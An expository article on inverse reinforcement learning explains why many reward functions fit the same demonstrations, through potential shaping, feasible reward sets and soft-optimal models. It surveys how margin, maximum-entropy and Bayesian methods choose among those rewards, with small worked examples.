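# Choosing one reward function among the many that explain the same demonstrations

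## Why do many reward functions explain the same demonstrations?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. A reward function represents what the agent is trying to achieve by giving a number to each action in each state of the world. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with this function and searches for behaviour that earns a high total. An economist might use IRL to infer what workers value in a job from the offers they accept, and an engineer might use it to turn a pilot's flying into a reward that a machine can optimise. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives both examples and points out that economists and computer scientists have worked for decades on the same model under different names.

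Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem to 1964, when Rudolf Kalman asked whether someone who watches an optimal controller can recover the cost function it minimises. Stuart Russell brought the problem to machine learning in an abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998), where he noted that it is ill-posed because even perfect knowledge of the behaviour does not determine the reward. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out the full set of rewards that make a given behaviour optimal. They called the size of that set "degeneracy" and treated it as a key issue for every algorithm they proposed.

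The simplest example is a reward function that gives everything the same value. All behaviour is equally good under it, so it fits any demonstrations but doesn't explain why the agent acted as it did. One could rule out this function by hand, but infinitely many others also fit, and most of them look sensible.

### States, policies and what a policy earns

Researchers usually set IRL in a Markov decision process. At each step, an agent in state s takes an action a, and the environment moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). For example, a commuter could have two states, home and office, and two actions, stay and go, where "go" moves her to the other place. She starts at home, and her reward function r(s,a) is 1 for staying at the office and 0 for everything else.

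A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. (A language model is also a policy, where the state is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text.) A prompt commuter always goes when at home and always stays when at the office. A hesitant commuter is equally likely to go or stay at each step at home, and always stays once she reaches the office.

Rewards that arrive later usually count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, and the value of a policy is the expected sum of these discounted rewards. At γ = 0.9, the prompt commuter earns 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + ... = 9, and the hesitant one earns about 8.2.

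It helps to reduce a policy to a list of frequencies. The occupancy measure d(s,a) is the discounted share of time that the policy spends on each pair of state and action:

d(s,a) = (1 − γ) × the expected sum over t of γ^t × [1 if the agent is in s and takes a at step t, otherwise 0]

The prompt commuter has occupancy 0.1 on going from home and 0.9 on staying at the office. These shares add up to 1, and a policy's earnings are now the sum of the rewards weighted by the shares, written r·d. The prompt commuter earns 0.9, which is her value of 9 times (1 − γ). A policy's suboptimality gap is how much less it earns than the best possible policy, which is the maximum of r·d′ over all achievable occupancies d′, minus r·d. The prompt commuter's gap is zero. The hesitant one earns about 0.82, so her gap is about 0.08.

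In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the observer knows the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor, and has a record of a demonstrator's behaviour, but does not know the reward function r.

### From reward to behaviour

Inferring a reward function from demonstrations requires an assumption about how reward leads to behaviour. This assumption is the behavioural model, and the amount of ambiguity depends heavily on it.

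The oldest assumption is that the demonstrator is exactly optimal, with a suboptimality gap of zero. People rarely act optimally, so in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) assume only that each demonstrator's gap stays below a declared bound ε.

Another family of models has the demonstrator choose at random, but favour better actions. The version that matters most here is the soft-optimal policy. Its owner maximises expected reward plus a bonus of λ times the entropy of her choices, a measure of how evenly she spreads them. The solution takes the form

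π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s)) / λ)

where Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) is the worth of taking a now and carrying on in the same manner, and V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ) is the worth of being in s. The number λ is the temperature. A high temperature flattens the choice towards a coin toss, and as λ falls to zero the agent becomes exactly optimal.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the soft-optimal policy from the similar Boltzmann-rational policy. Both pick actions with exponential weights, but a Boltzmann-rational agent values each action as if she would act perfectly from the next step on, while a soft-optimal agent takes her own future randomness into account.

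### Where the extra rewards come from

Some of the ambiguity is only a matter of units. Adding 5 to every reward gives an agent that acts forever the same extra reward whatever it does, and doubling every reward doesn't change what an optimal agent does. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this kind of ambiguity "representational" and regard it as superficial. Whether four states have rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) or (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) is like the choice between cents and dollars. They fix the units by setting the lowest reward to 0 and the highest to 1.

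The constant reward is harder to rule out, and Amin and Singh point out that no number of experiments can do it. An agent with a constant reward is indifferent between all outcomes, so it may behave in any way, including exactly like an agent that prefers some outcomes to others. An algorithm that could reliably recognise indifferent agents would therefore sometimes misclassify an agent with preferences as indifferent.

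Rescaling the rewards leaves behaviour unchanged only if the demonstrator is optimal. If a soft-optimal agent's rewards double while its temperature stays at 1, it picks the better actions more often, and an observer can see the difference. But doubled rewards at temperature 2 produce the same behaviour as the original rewards at temperature 1, so an observer who doesn't know the temperature can't determine the scale of the rewards.

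Potential shaping is subtler, and it does more than change units. Pick any function Φ that gives a number to each state, and replace the reward with

r′(s,a,s′) = r(s,a) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the commuter example, let Φ be 0 at home and 10 at the office. Staying at the office used to earn 1 and now earns 1 + 9 − 10 = 0. Going to the office used to earn 0 and now earns 9, and leaving it now earns −10. Every policy still earns the same total as before, including 9 for the prompt policy and about 8.2 for the hesitant one. This holds even though the new rewards seem to describe someone who likes arriving at work and doesn't care about the hours that follow, rather than someone who likes being there.

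Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from state s to state s′, and almost all of these terms cancel in the discounted sum. The first step adds γΦ(s₁). The second subtracts Φ(s₁), which discounting turns into −γΦ(s₁). The same cancellation happens at every later step, so only −Φ(s₀) remains, and no action can change the agent's starting state. Adding a constant k to all rewards is the special case where Φ equals −k/(1 − γ) everywhere. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that shaping preserves the optimal policies. They also proved that, without assumptions about the environment, no change to the reward other than shaping and positive rescaling is guaranteed to preserve them.

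Demonstrations also put only loose limits on the rewards for actions the demonstrator never took. The prompt commuter never leaves the office once she is there. Staying forever is worth 10 to her. Leaving would earn some amount x and put her back home with prospects worth 9, or 8.1 after discounting. Her behaviour is optimal as long as x is at most 1.9, so the record would look the same whether x were 1.9 or minus a million. If the model also contained an airport that she had no way to reach, the rewards there could be anything. Real records limit the rewards even less, because they usually consist of a few trajectories rather than a complete policy. Amin and Singh handle that case by keeping every reward under which some completion of the partly observed policy would be optimal.

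### The feasible reward set

The feasible reward set is the collection of all rewards consistent with the demonstrations under the chosen behavioural model. For an optimal demonstrator with occupancy d_E, a reward r belongs to it when

r·d_E ≥ r·d for every occupancy d that some policy can achieve.

Each of these conditions is a linear inequality in r. That gives the set a flat-sided, convex shape: if two rewards explain the behaviour, so does any average of them. Ng and Russell first found such a description for rewards that depend on the state alone. In matrix form, as Amin and Singh restate it, the condition is

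(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ r ≥ 0 for every action a,

where P_π holds the transition probabilities under the demonstrator's policy and P_a those under always taking a. The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹ r is simply the value of each state if the agent follows the demonstrator. So the inequality holds when, in every state, the demonstrated action leads on average to next states at least as valuable as any other action would.

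Kim and colleagues add a normalisation, a condition for selecting among rewards that lead to the same behaviour. They require all rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1, which rules out rescaled copies of the same reward. But a reward that gives every state and action the same value still satisfies all the inequalities, each as an equality. Kim and colleagues call such rewards degenerate because they fail to separate the demonstrator's behaviour from worse behaviour. A program that searches the set may return one if it has no further instructions for choosing among the rewards.

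If the demonstrators are merely decent, the condition loosens to a gap of at most ε, and the set grows.

For a soft-optimal demonstrator the feasible set has a quite different form. Set the temperature to 1 and suppose the policy π gives every action some positive probability. Then the rewards that explain π are exactly

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + c(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) c(s′)

or, for short, r = log π + c − γPc, where c is any function of the state whatsoever.

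To prove this, we first assume that π is soft-optimal for r, so log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Substituting Q = r + γPV and rearranging gives r = log π + V − γPV, which has the required form with c = V. Conversely, we take any c and define r = log π + c − γPc. If we use c as the value function, then Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ(Pc)(s,a) = log π(a|s) + c(s). Since the probabilities π(a|s) sum to 1, the log of the summed exponentials of Q is c(s), so c satisfies the equation that defines V. That equation has only one solution when γ < 1, so V = c and the soft-optimal policy is exp(Q − V) = π.

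Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must sum to 1. That leaves n unknowns, the values c(s), one for each state. Cao and colleagues, who proved the theorem in this setting, describe the difficulty as separating immediate rewards from future ones. A demonstrator's choices show how much she prefers one action to another overall, but not how much of that preference concerns what happens now and how much concerns where the action leads.

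Economists had already reached this result by a different route. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, studied people who choose among a few alternatives, such as retiring or continuing to work, while random shocks that no observer sees affect their preferences. John Rust had shown in 1994 that choices alone do not determine preferences in models of this kind, and Magnac and Thesmar worked out how much is left undetermined. They proved that in a two-period model, exactly one set of remaining utilities fits the data once an analyst fixes the discount factor, the distribution of the shocks, and the present and future utility of one reference alternative. If the analyst fixes those quantities differently, another set fits just as well. Kang shows that when the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution (a standard skewed bell curve) of unit scale, these people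 behave identically to soft-optimal agents at temperature 1. The undetermined utility of the reference alternative corresponds to c.

Any two rewards in the soft-optimal set differ by a term c − γPc, which is potential shaping with Φ = −c, averaged over next states. So if the temperature and the environment are known and the demonstrator visits every state, shaping is the only ambiguity. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend such identifiability results from finite to general, possibly continuous, state and action spaces.

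When c = 0, the formula reduces to r = log π, which means the agent values each action according to how likely she is to take it. This reward is always feasible and does not depend on the discount factor, so the same behaviour fits both a patient planner and someone who ignores the future. Magnac and Thesmar credit Charles Manski with the economists' version of this point, that for every dynamic model of choice there is a static model with identical predictions.

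The formula depends on the demonstrator's randomness. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to agents who maximise reward plus a strongly convex regulariser other than entropy. The identifiability condition stays the same, though the recovered reward changes. The theory does not cover a demonstrator who always takes the best action. Her choices show which action is best, but not how much worse the others are.

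### Three actions and a perfect record

A small example illustrates that loss. There is one state with three actions, a1, a2 and a3, and the demonstrator always takes a1. A candidate reward function is a triple (r1, r2, r3) of non-negative numbers that sum to 1. Since the state never changes, a policy's occupancy measure is the share of time it spends on each action, so the demonstrator's is (1, 0, 0).

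If she is optimal, the feasible set consists of all triples with r1 ≥ r2 and r1 ≥ r3. Drawn on paper, the possible triples fill a triangle, and the feasible ones fill a four-sided third of it, with these corners:

| Corner | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | Only a1 is worth anything |
| (1/2, 1/2, 0) | a2 is as good as a1, and a3 is worthless |
| (1/2, 0, 1/2) | a3 is as good as a1, and a2 is worthless |
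| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | All three are equally good |

Every other feasible reward is a weighted average of these four. The last corner is the fully degenerate reward. The second and third are partly degenerate, since each gives a1 the same reward as one alternative. Shaping plays no role here, because with a single state it can only add the same constant to all three rewards, so they would no longer sum to 1. Many rewards remain feasible because the demonstrations reveal only the demonstrator's favourite action.

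More demonstrations of a1 would not narrow the feasible set. The observer's estimate of the occupancy is (1, 0, 0) after one demonstration and stays the same after a billion, only with more confidence. The feasible set depends on the demonstrations only through that occupancy, so the inequalities r1 ≥ r2 and r1 ≥ r3 do not change and all four corners remain.

Exact optimality includes no assumption about how the demonstrator breaks ties, so even a billion repetitions of a1 don't count against indifference between a1 and a2. They do if we add the assumption that the demonstrator chooses uniformly at random among equally good actions. Twenty straight choices of a1 then have a probability of about one in a million under (1/2, 1/2, 0), and the three corners with ties soon become very implausible. Rewards close to those corners remain plausible, however. For example, (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) makes a1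 only slightly better than the other actions, but it predicts the same unbroken record of a1 as (1, 0, 0), so no number of demonstrations can distinguish the two.

The soft-optimal model fits the demonstrator in this example poorly. At temperature 1, even the reward (1, 0, 0) would have her take a1 only about 58% of the time, and no finite reward makes a soft-optimal agent always choose a1. If she instead chooses a1 in 70% of cases, a2 in 20% and a3 in 10%, and the rewards are not normalised, the model determines the differences between them. The reward for a1 is higher than that for a2 by log(0.7/0.2), about 1.25, and higher than that for a3 by log(0.7/0.1), about 1.95. The rewards are then fixed except for a constant that can be added to all three.

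With more than one state, that leftover constant becomes the whole function c. Further demonstrations improve the estimate of π, and hence of log π, but do not constrain c. Kang argues that if two rewards lead to the same policy in the same environment, they generate records with the same probabilities, so no method that uses only the records can favour one of them. Skalse and colleagues call a reward in this position partially identifiable. Observing the same agent in a second environment, or at a second discount rate, can add equations that do constrain c.

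## When does it matter which reward is chosen?

Two rewards can imply different motives for a demonstrator and still lead to the same answer to an observer's question. For example, the commuter's original reward and its shaped version rank the prompt and hesitant routines in the same order, so a planner comparing those routines can use either reward. The choice does matter to a psychologist who wants to know whether the commuter enjoys her working hours, because the two rewards imply different answers.

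Skalse and colleagues turned this observation into a definition. They treat a source of data as a function f, which takes a reward and returns what an observer with unlimited data would see, such as a soft-optimal policy. They treat a use of the reward as another function g, which takes a reward and returns whatever someone wants to compute from it, such as an optimal policy. If the true reward is R*, the observer sees f(R*) and may settle on any R with f(R) = f(R*). The use tolerates the ambiguity of the data if

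f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂), for all rewards R₁ and R₂.

It doesn't matter which reward the observer picks when every remaining candidate leads to the same answer. Skalse and colleagues call this property ambiguity tolerance.

### An ordering of data and uses

Data sources and uses are both functions of the reward, so they fit into a single ordering. The position of each depends on which changes to the reward leave it unaffected. Shaping and rescaling are two such changes. A third, redistribution, is possible because Skalse and colleagues let the reward r(s,a,s′) depend on the next state. Redistribution moves reward between an action's possible next states while keeping the average the same. For example, if an action leads to two states with equal probability, a reward of 1 in both has the same average as 2 in one and 0 in the other.

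| Computed from the reward | Changes to the reward that have no effect |
|---|---|
| Value of each action under optimal behaviour | Redistribution |
| Soft-optimal or Boltzmann-rational policy | Redistribution and shaping |
| Ranking of all policies | Redistribution, shaping and positive rescaling |
| Set of optimal policies | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |

Each row allows all the changes in the rows above it, and more. Data from one row are therefore enough to compute anything in the rows below it, but generally not anything in the rows above. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude that soft-optimal demonstrations determine how all policies rank in the demonstrator's own environment. They call the remaining ambiguity "unproblematic", provided that the demonstrator behaves as the model assumes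 and nobody uses the reward in another environment.

Demonstrations from an exactly optimal agent have fewer uses. They are enough to find an optimal policy if we assume that the demonstrator sometimes takes each optimal action. Otherwise a planner may end up with the constant reward and take a3 forever. Skalse and Abate prove that these demonstrations do not generally determine the ranking of the other policies, unless the environment has only one state and two actions. In the three-action example, the rewards (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) both make a1 the best action but rank the other two in opposite orders.

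Skalse and colleagues also place comparisons between trajectories in the ordering. If a judge always picks the better of two trajectories, her choices reveal a ranking, but not whether a certain, middling outcome is better than a coin toss between the best and the worst. Her choices may therefore not determine the optimal policy in an environment with chance events. A judge who makes more mistakes when two trajectories are close in value is more informative, because her error rate reveals how far apart they are. This advantage depends on unlimited data and on her errors following exactly the assumed pattern.

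### The same environment and the same discount

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) contains a theorem that makes the harmless case precise for soft-optimal demonstrators. Fix the transition probabilities and the discount factor, and let r and r′ be two rewards that explain the demonstrator's policy. Then for any two policies π₁ and π₂ and any starting state s that the data cover,

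V(π₁, s; r) − V(π₂, s; r) = V(π₁, s; r′) − V(π₂, s; r′)

where V(π, s; r) is the value of following π from s under the reward r. The proof takes one step. The two rewards differ only by shaping, which adds the same amount to the value of every policy that starts in s, so the subtraction removes it.

An analyst who only wants to compare policies thus doesn't need to find the true reward. She can estimate π, how often the demonstrator takes each action, and use the reward r = log π, which is always feasible. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) proves the same result and uses it to construct confidence intervals for how much better one policy is than another.

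They also show that log π correctly predicts what the demonstrator would do if she lost some of her options. For example, the one-state demonstrator chooses a1 in 70% of cases, a2 in 20% and a3 in 10%. If a1 disappears, every reward that explains her choices predicts that she will take a2 two-thirds of the time and a3 one-third. With several states, removing options also changes the value of future states, but the candidate rewards still agree because shaping doesn't affect the new soft-optimal policy either.

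The theorem covers comparisons between policies that begin in the same state, but not comparisons between starting states. Under the commuter's original reward, her best policy is worth 10 from the office and 9 from home. Under the shaped reward, it is worth 0 from the office and still 9 from home. Someone deciding where she should start the day would therefore choose the office under the original reward and home under the shaped one, even though the environment is the same.

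### Two actions that swap destinations

Candidate rewards can also stop agreeing when the environment changes. Suppose an agent starts in state s0 with a discount factor of 0.9. Action a leads to s1 and action b leads to s2, and the agent stays forever in whichever state it reaches. The true reward is 1 for taking a and 0 for everything else.

We can shape this reward with c(s1) = 5 and c = 0 in the other two states. Taking a then earns 1 − 0.9 × 5 = −3.5 immediately, and each step in s1 earns 5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0.5. From s1, these rewards are worth 5, or 4.5 after one step of discounting. In total, a is still worth −3.5 + 4.5 = 1 and b is still worth 0, so no demonstration in this environment can distinguish the two rewards.

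If the destinations swap, so that a leads to s2 and b leads to s1, the totals are:

| Reward and destinations | Total for a | Total for b |
|---|---|---|
| True reward, original destinations | 1 | 0 |
| Shaped reward, original destinations | −3.5 + 4.5 = 1 | 0 |
| True reward, swapped destinations | 1 | 0 |
| Shaped reward, swapped destinations | −3.5 | 4.5 |

Before the swap, the penalty of 4.5 for taking a cancelled the later income from s1. After the swap, a still carries the penalty, but b now collects the income. A planner that optimises the shaped reward therefore chooses b and loses all the available reward. The shaped reward also predicts behaviour poorly. A soft-optimal agent with the true reward and temperature 1 takes a about 73% of the time both before and after the swap, but the shaped reward predicts that it will take b more than 99.9% of the time after the swap.

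Changing the discount factor can have the same effect. With the original destinations, the shaped reward makes b the better action when γ is below 0.875, because the later reward no longer outweighs the penalty. Under the true reward, a is better at every discount factor. If c(s1) were 50 instead of 5, the switch would happen at about 0.898, so lowering γ slightly from 0.9 would be enough.

Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. They use a scale from 0 to 1 to measure how differently two rewards rank policies. If the discount factor changes at all, and actions have some influence on what happens next, the rewards that fit a demonstrator's behaviour can differ by as much as the scale allows. The same is true if the transition probabilities change in even one state, at least when rewards may depend on the next state.

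A slippery grid is one example of how changed transitions can matter. An agent that tries to step right lands directly to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, each with probability one third. A reward of 1 for each of these moves averages 1, and so does a reward of −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal one. On a grid that isn't slippery, only the straight move happens, so the first reward favours going right and the second favours going left.

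These theorems rule out a guarantee of transfer, but a particular inferred reward may still transfer well. They also place no limit on how extreme the candidates can be, and adding one can change the result. In the swapped example, if the observer knew that c(s1) was below 0.55 and that c was 0 elsewhere, a would remain the better action under every candidate.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, raise a related objection to ambiguity tolerance. It is a yes-or-no test, so it doesn't distinguish a trivial disagreement between candidate rewards from a disastrous one, and it is often hard to check. They instead calculate the largest loss the ambiguity could cause in a given use, assuming the user makes the safest available choice.

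### What transfers to a new environment

In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) ask when a reward inferred in one environment leads to near-optimal behaviour in another. They had already proved that perfect transfer to a broad range of environments requires knowing the reward up to a constant. One soft-optimal demonstrator can't provide this if the reward may take any form. For approximate transfer, they prove that one demonstrator can be enough if the new transition probabilities are close to the old ones. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's results because Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour accept a small loss and consider a bounded set of rewards that do not depend on the next state.

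They also show that a reward can fit the data well and still be completely wrong. Their demonstrator prefers one of two states. Her actions have no effect on where she goes in one environment and almost none in another, so she acts nearly at random in both. The opposite reward explains this behaviour almost as well as her true one. Knowing her two policies exactly would be enough to tell the rewards apart, but a finite set of demonstrations may not be. In a third environment, where the agent can choose whether to stay in the state she prefers, the reversed reward leads it to leave.

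Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate the error that more data can fix from the error that it can't. Their method collects N demonstrations from a soft-optimal expert across a set of training environments. With high probability, the loss from using the inferred reward in a new environment is at most of the order of

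1/N + g × B²

leaving out logarithms and some constants. B limits the size of the reward. The number g measures how strongly good behaviour in the new environment depends on parts of the reward that none of the training environments reveal. In the swapped example, c(s1) is such a part. More demonstrations shrink the first term and leave the second unchanged.

The experiments used small random environments with 20 states, five actions and simulated experts. After 100 demonstrations, each method was tested in 1,000 new environments and scored by its worst loss. Averaged over repeated runs, this loss was 0.18 for a reward inferred from a single environment, 0.15 for a policy copied from the expert in a single environment, and 0.03 for a reward inferred from ten diverse environments visited in rotation. In this test, inferring a reward worked better than copying the policy only when the demonstrations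 came from several environments, even though the usual argument for inferring a reward is that it should transfer better.

Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the statistical error that remains after an analyst has removed the ambiguity by assumption. Their assumption is a normalisation that fixes the average reward in each state under a chosen policy. If an analyst estimates the reward in the old environment and then plans with it in the new one, any error in the estimate carries over in direct proportion. Hao and colleagues instead solve the equations for both environments together, which cancels the direct effect of errors in the old environment's equation. They prove bounds on the resulting loss and support the comparison with tests in a simulator of sepsis treatment. Their guarantees apply to the reward that the normalisation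 selects. If the demonstrator's real reward doesn't satisfy the normalisation, a precise estimate can still produce the wrong behaviour in the new environment.

Even knowing the right reward may not be enough to predict an agent's actions, because they also depend on the agent's beliefs about the world. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study an observer who sees an AI system's decisions, their consequences and the utility it receives. They assume that the system maximises expected utility and correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where the observer watches it. They call the system weakly predictable in a new environment if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if she can rule out all but one.

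In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure also affects the outcome. An observer wants to know which treatment it would choose for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a certain level. Two models of the disease fit all the observations. In one, the first treatment works for 20% of these patients and the second for 80%. In the other, the figures are 80% and 40%. The observer can't tell which model the AI has learned, so she can't rule out either treatment.

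Bellot and colleagues derive the exact condition under which an observer can rule out a decision after an intervention of this kind. She can calculate it from the behaviour she has already seen. The condition is easier to meet if the intervention produces circumstances that were already common, for example if most patients had that blood pressure before taking the drug.

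## How can one reward be picked without a reference policy?

An observer who has only the demonstrations needs a rule for choosing one reward. Each rule that researchers have proposed adds an assumption that the demonstrator's behaviour doesn't support. These assumptions are easiest to see in the example with one state and three actions, where the demonstrator always takes a1 and the feasible rewards fill a four-sided region with corners (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0), (1/2, 0, 1/2) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

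### The widest margin

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that best separates the demonstrator's policy from worse ones. In each state, they subtract the value of the next-best action from the value of the demonstrated action. They then look for the reward that maximises

Σ over s of [Q(s, demonstrated action) − Q(s, next-best action)] − λ Σ |r|

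The search covers only feasible rewards below a fixed size, because doubling a reward also doubles its margin. The term with λ penalises the total size of the rewards, which favours functions that are zero in most states. The Gradient's introduction *Learning from humans* shows that the inferred reward becomes simpler as λ grows. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give a variant that subtracts the value of every other action, not only the next-best one. Both versions are linear programs, which computers solve quickly.

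In the example, the margin is r1 minus the larger of r2 and r3, so the rule picks (1, 0, 0). The penalty doesn't affect this choice because all normalised rewards have the same total. It does matter if r1, r2 and r3 can instead each lie anywhere between −1 and 1. The rule then picks (1, −1, −1) when λ is below 1/2 and (1, 0, 0) when λ is between 1/2 and 1. When λ is above 1, the penalty on any nonzero reward exceeds its margin, so the rule picks the degenerate reward (0, 0, 0).

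Margin rules implicitly assume that the demonstrator prefers her chosen action as strongly as the feasible rewards allow. A record of her choosing a1, however long, doesn't support this assumption. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, call margin rules heuristic because their justification rarely extends beyond imitation. A planner that only has to act like the demonstrator in her own environment benefits from a reward that rates her actions clearly above the alternatives, even if that reward exaggerates her preferences.

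Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) developed the idea into maximum-margin planning. They build the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as the length of a road or its speed limit, and they demand a wider margin over behaviour that differs more from the demonstrations. In the form that lecture slides by Songhwai Oh give, with a single demonstrated policy and slightly simplified notation, the problem is to

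minimise ½|w|² + Cζ, subject to w·F(d_E) + ζ ≥ w·F(d) + l·d for every achievable occupancy d

Here w holds the feature weights and F(d) the average features under occupancy d. The analyst chooses the loss l, which assigns a penalty to each departure from the demonstrated behaviour. The slack ζ lets the demonstrator fall short of the required margin, with a penalty of C per unit of shortfall. Since l fixes the margin, the smallest weights that achieve it also give the widest margin relative to their size.

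We give each of the three actions its own feature and make C large enough that the solution uses no slack. With a loss of 1 for both a2 and a3, the solution is w = (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), which normalises to (1, 0, 0). Raising the loss for a3 to 2 gives (1, 0, −1), which normalises to (2/3, 1/3, 0). The second reward ranks a2 above a3 only because the analyst gave a3 a larger loss, since the demonstrations don't show which of the two the demonstrator prefers.

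Margin methods also suit only a consistent demonstrator. If she takes a1 in 70% of cases, a2 in 20% and a3 in 10%, her average reward can't exceed what she would get by always taking the best of the three actions. No reward function gives her mixture a positive margin over every alternative, so the method has to make up the difference with slack, which treats her variation as error.

### Maximum entropy

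*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) replaced the margin with a probability distribution over whole trajectories. The distribution must have the same average features as the demonstrations. Many distributions meet this condition, so the method picks the one with the highest entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as the condition permits.

The reward emerges from the mathematics of this choice. We maximise −Σ P(τ) log P(τ) over distributions P whose average features match the demonstrated ones and whose probabilities sum to 1. With a Lagrange multiplier θ for each feature, setting the derivative with respect to P(τ) to zero gives log P(τ) = θ·f(τ) + constant, and therefore

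P(τ) = exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z

where f(τ) is the feature total of trajectory τ and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The multipliers act as reward weights, so a trajectory becomes exponentially more likely as its total reward rises. A computer can find them by starting from a guess and repeatedly adjusting θ in proportion to the demonstrated features minus the features that the current θ predicts.

This formula works for environments without chance events. If chance plays a part, the 2008 method multiplies each trajectory's weight by the probability of its random outcomes, which makes the agent look too fond of risk. For example, a sure reward of 1 and a coin toss between 0 and 2 have the same expected value, so a soft-optimal agent takes each option half the time. The 2008 formula gives the sure reward a weight of e, about 2.7, and the coin toss a weight of (1 + e²)/2, about 4.2, so it predicts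 that the agent will take the coin toss 61% of the time, as though the agent could influence how the coin lands.

Ziebart fixed this flaw in 2010 by measuring the entropy of each choice given only what the agent knows when making it. The resulting method, maximum causal entropy IRL, models the agent as following the soft-optimal policy. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes this method as the most popular formulation of IRL.

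Maximum entropy predicted drivers' routes better than maximum-margin planning in an early comparison reproduced in lecture slides from the University of Toronto. The models used 22 road features, such as type, speed and number of lanes. On average, the maximum-entropy prediction matched 78.8% of a driver's actual route, compared with 77.3% for a Bayesian-style model of individual choices, 75.3% for maximum-margin planning and 72.4% for a simple rule based on travel time. These differences are modest, and they can't show which method came closest to the drivers' real motives, because two rewards that differ only by shaping would lead to the same predicted routes and so the same score.

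Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning selects a single distribution over behaviour, but every reward that leads to this distribution remains a candidate. If the reward may take any form, those candidates are exactly the shaping class r = log π + c − γPc from the first section. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the method as choosing "the most non-committal consistent reward", but that description fits the behaviour better than the reward.

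In practice, the algorithm's starting point determines which reward is picked. Shaping doesn't change the predicted behaviour, so it doesn't change how well the reward fits. An algorithm that climbs towards a better fit therefore never moves in a shaping direction. If it starts with all rewards at zero and takes plain gradient steps, it ends at the feasible reward with the smallest sum of squares. For the demonstrator who mixes her actions 70/20/10, that is (1.07, −0.19, −0.88). If it starts with all rewards at 5, it ends at (6.07, 4.81, 4.12). Lazzati and Meletti note in their paper on robustness that these methods leave the choice among equally well-fitting rewards to the optimiser.

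Under the soft-optimal model, no finite reward exactly fits the demonstrator who always takes a1, so the fit keeps improving as the rewards grow. Starting from zero, the algorithm moves through multiples of (2, −1, −1) without converging. If we require normalised rewards, the best fit is (1, 0, 0), which the margin rule also gives.

Restricting the form of the reward can remove the ambiguity that entropy leaves. The route model had only 22 weights to find, whereas a table with a separate reward for each action at each junction would leave one number per junction undetermined. The weights are unique as long as no combination of the features amounts to shaping. The analyst's choice of features then determines which reward is selected, and the inferred motives are limited to those the features can express. Matching a poor demonstrator's average features also means matching their mistakes.

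### A prior over rewards

Rather than choose one reward immediately, an observer could give each candidate a probability. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with a prior distribution P(r) over rewards and update it with each observed action. Their demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational: she takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(αQ*(s,a)), where Q* is the action's value if she acts perfectly afterwards. The number α is the inverse of the temperature and expresses the observer's confidence in her ability. After observing a series of choices, the observer assigns each reward the probability

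P(r | choices) ∝ P(r) × Π P(aᵢ | sᵢ, r)

Which reward is picked depends mostly on the prior. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior over bounded rewards for an observer who knows nothing about them. If most states probably have negligible rewards, they suggest a Gaussian or Laplacian prior, which concentrates near zero. A Beta distribution with peaks at both ends can describe a planning problem, which usually has a few valuable goals and many worthless states. For an adventure game with treasure and locked doors, they use a prior that links the rewards of similar situations, because a locked door no longer matters to a player who has just picked up the treasure.

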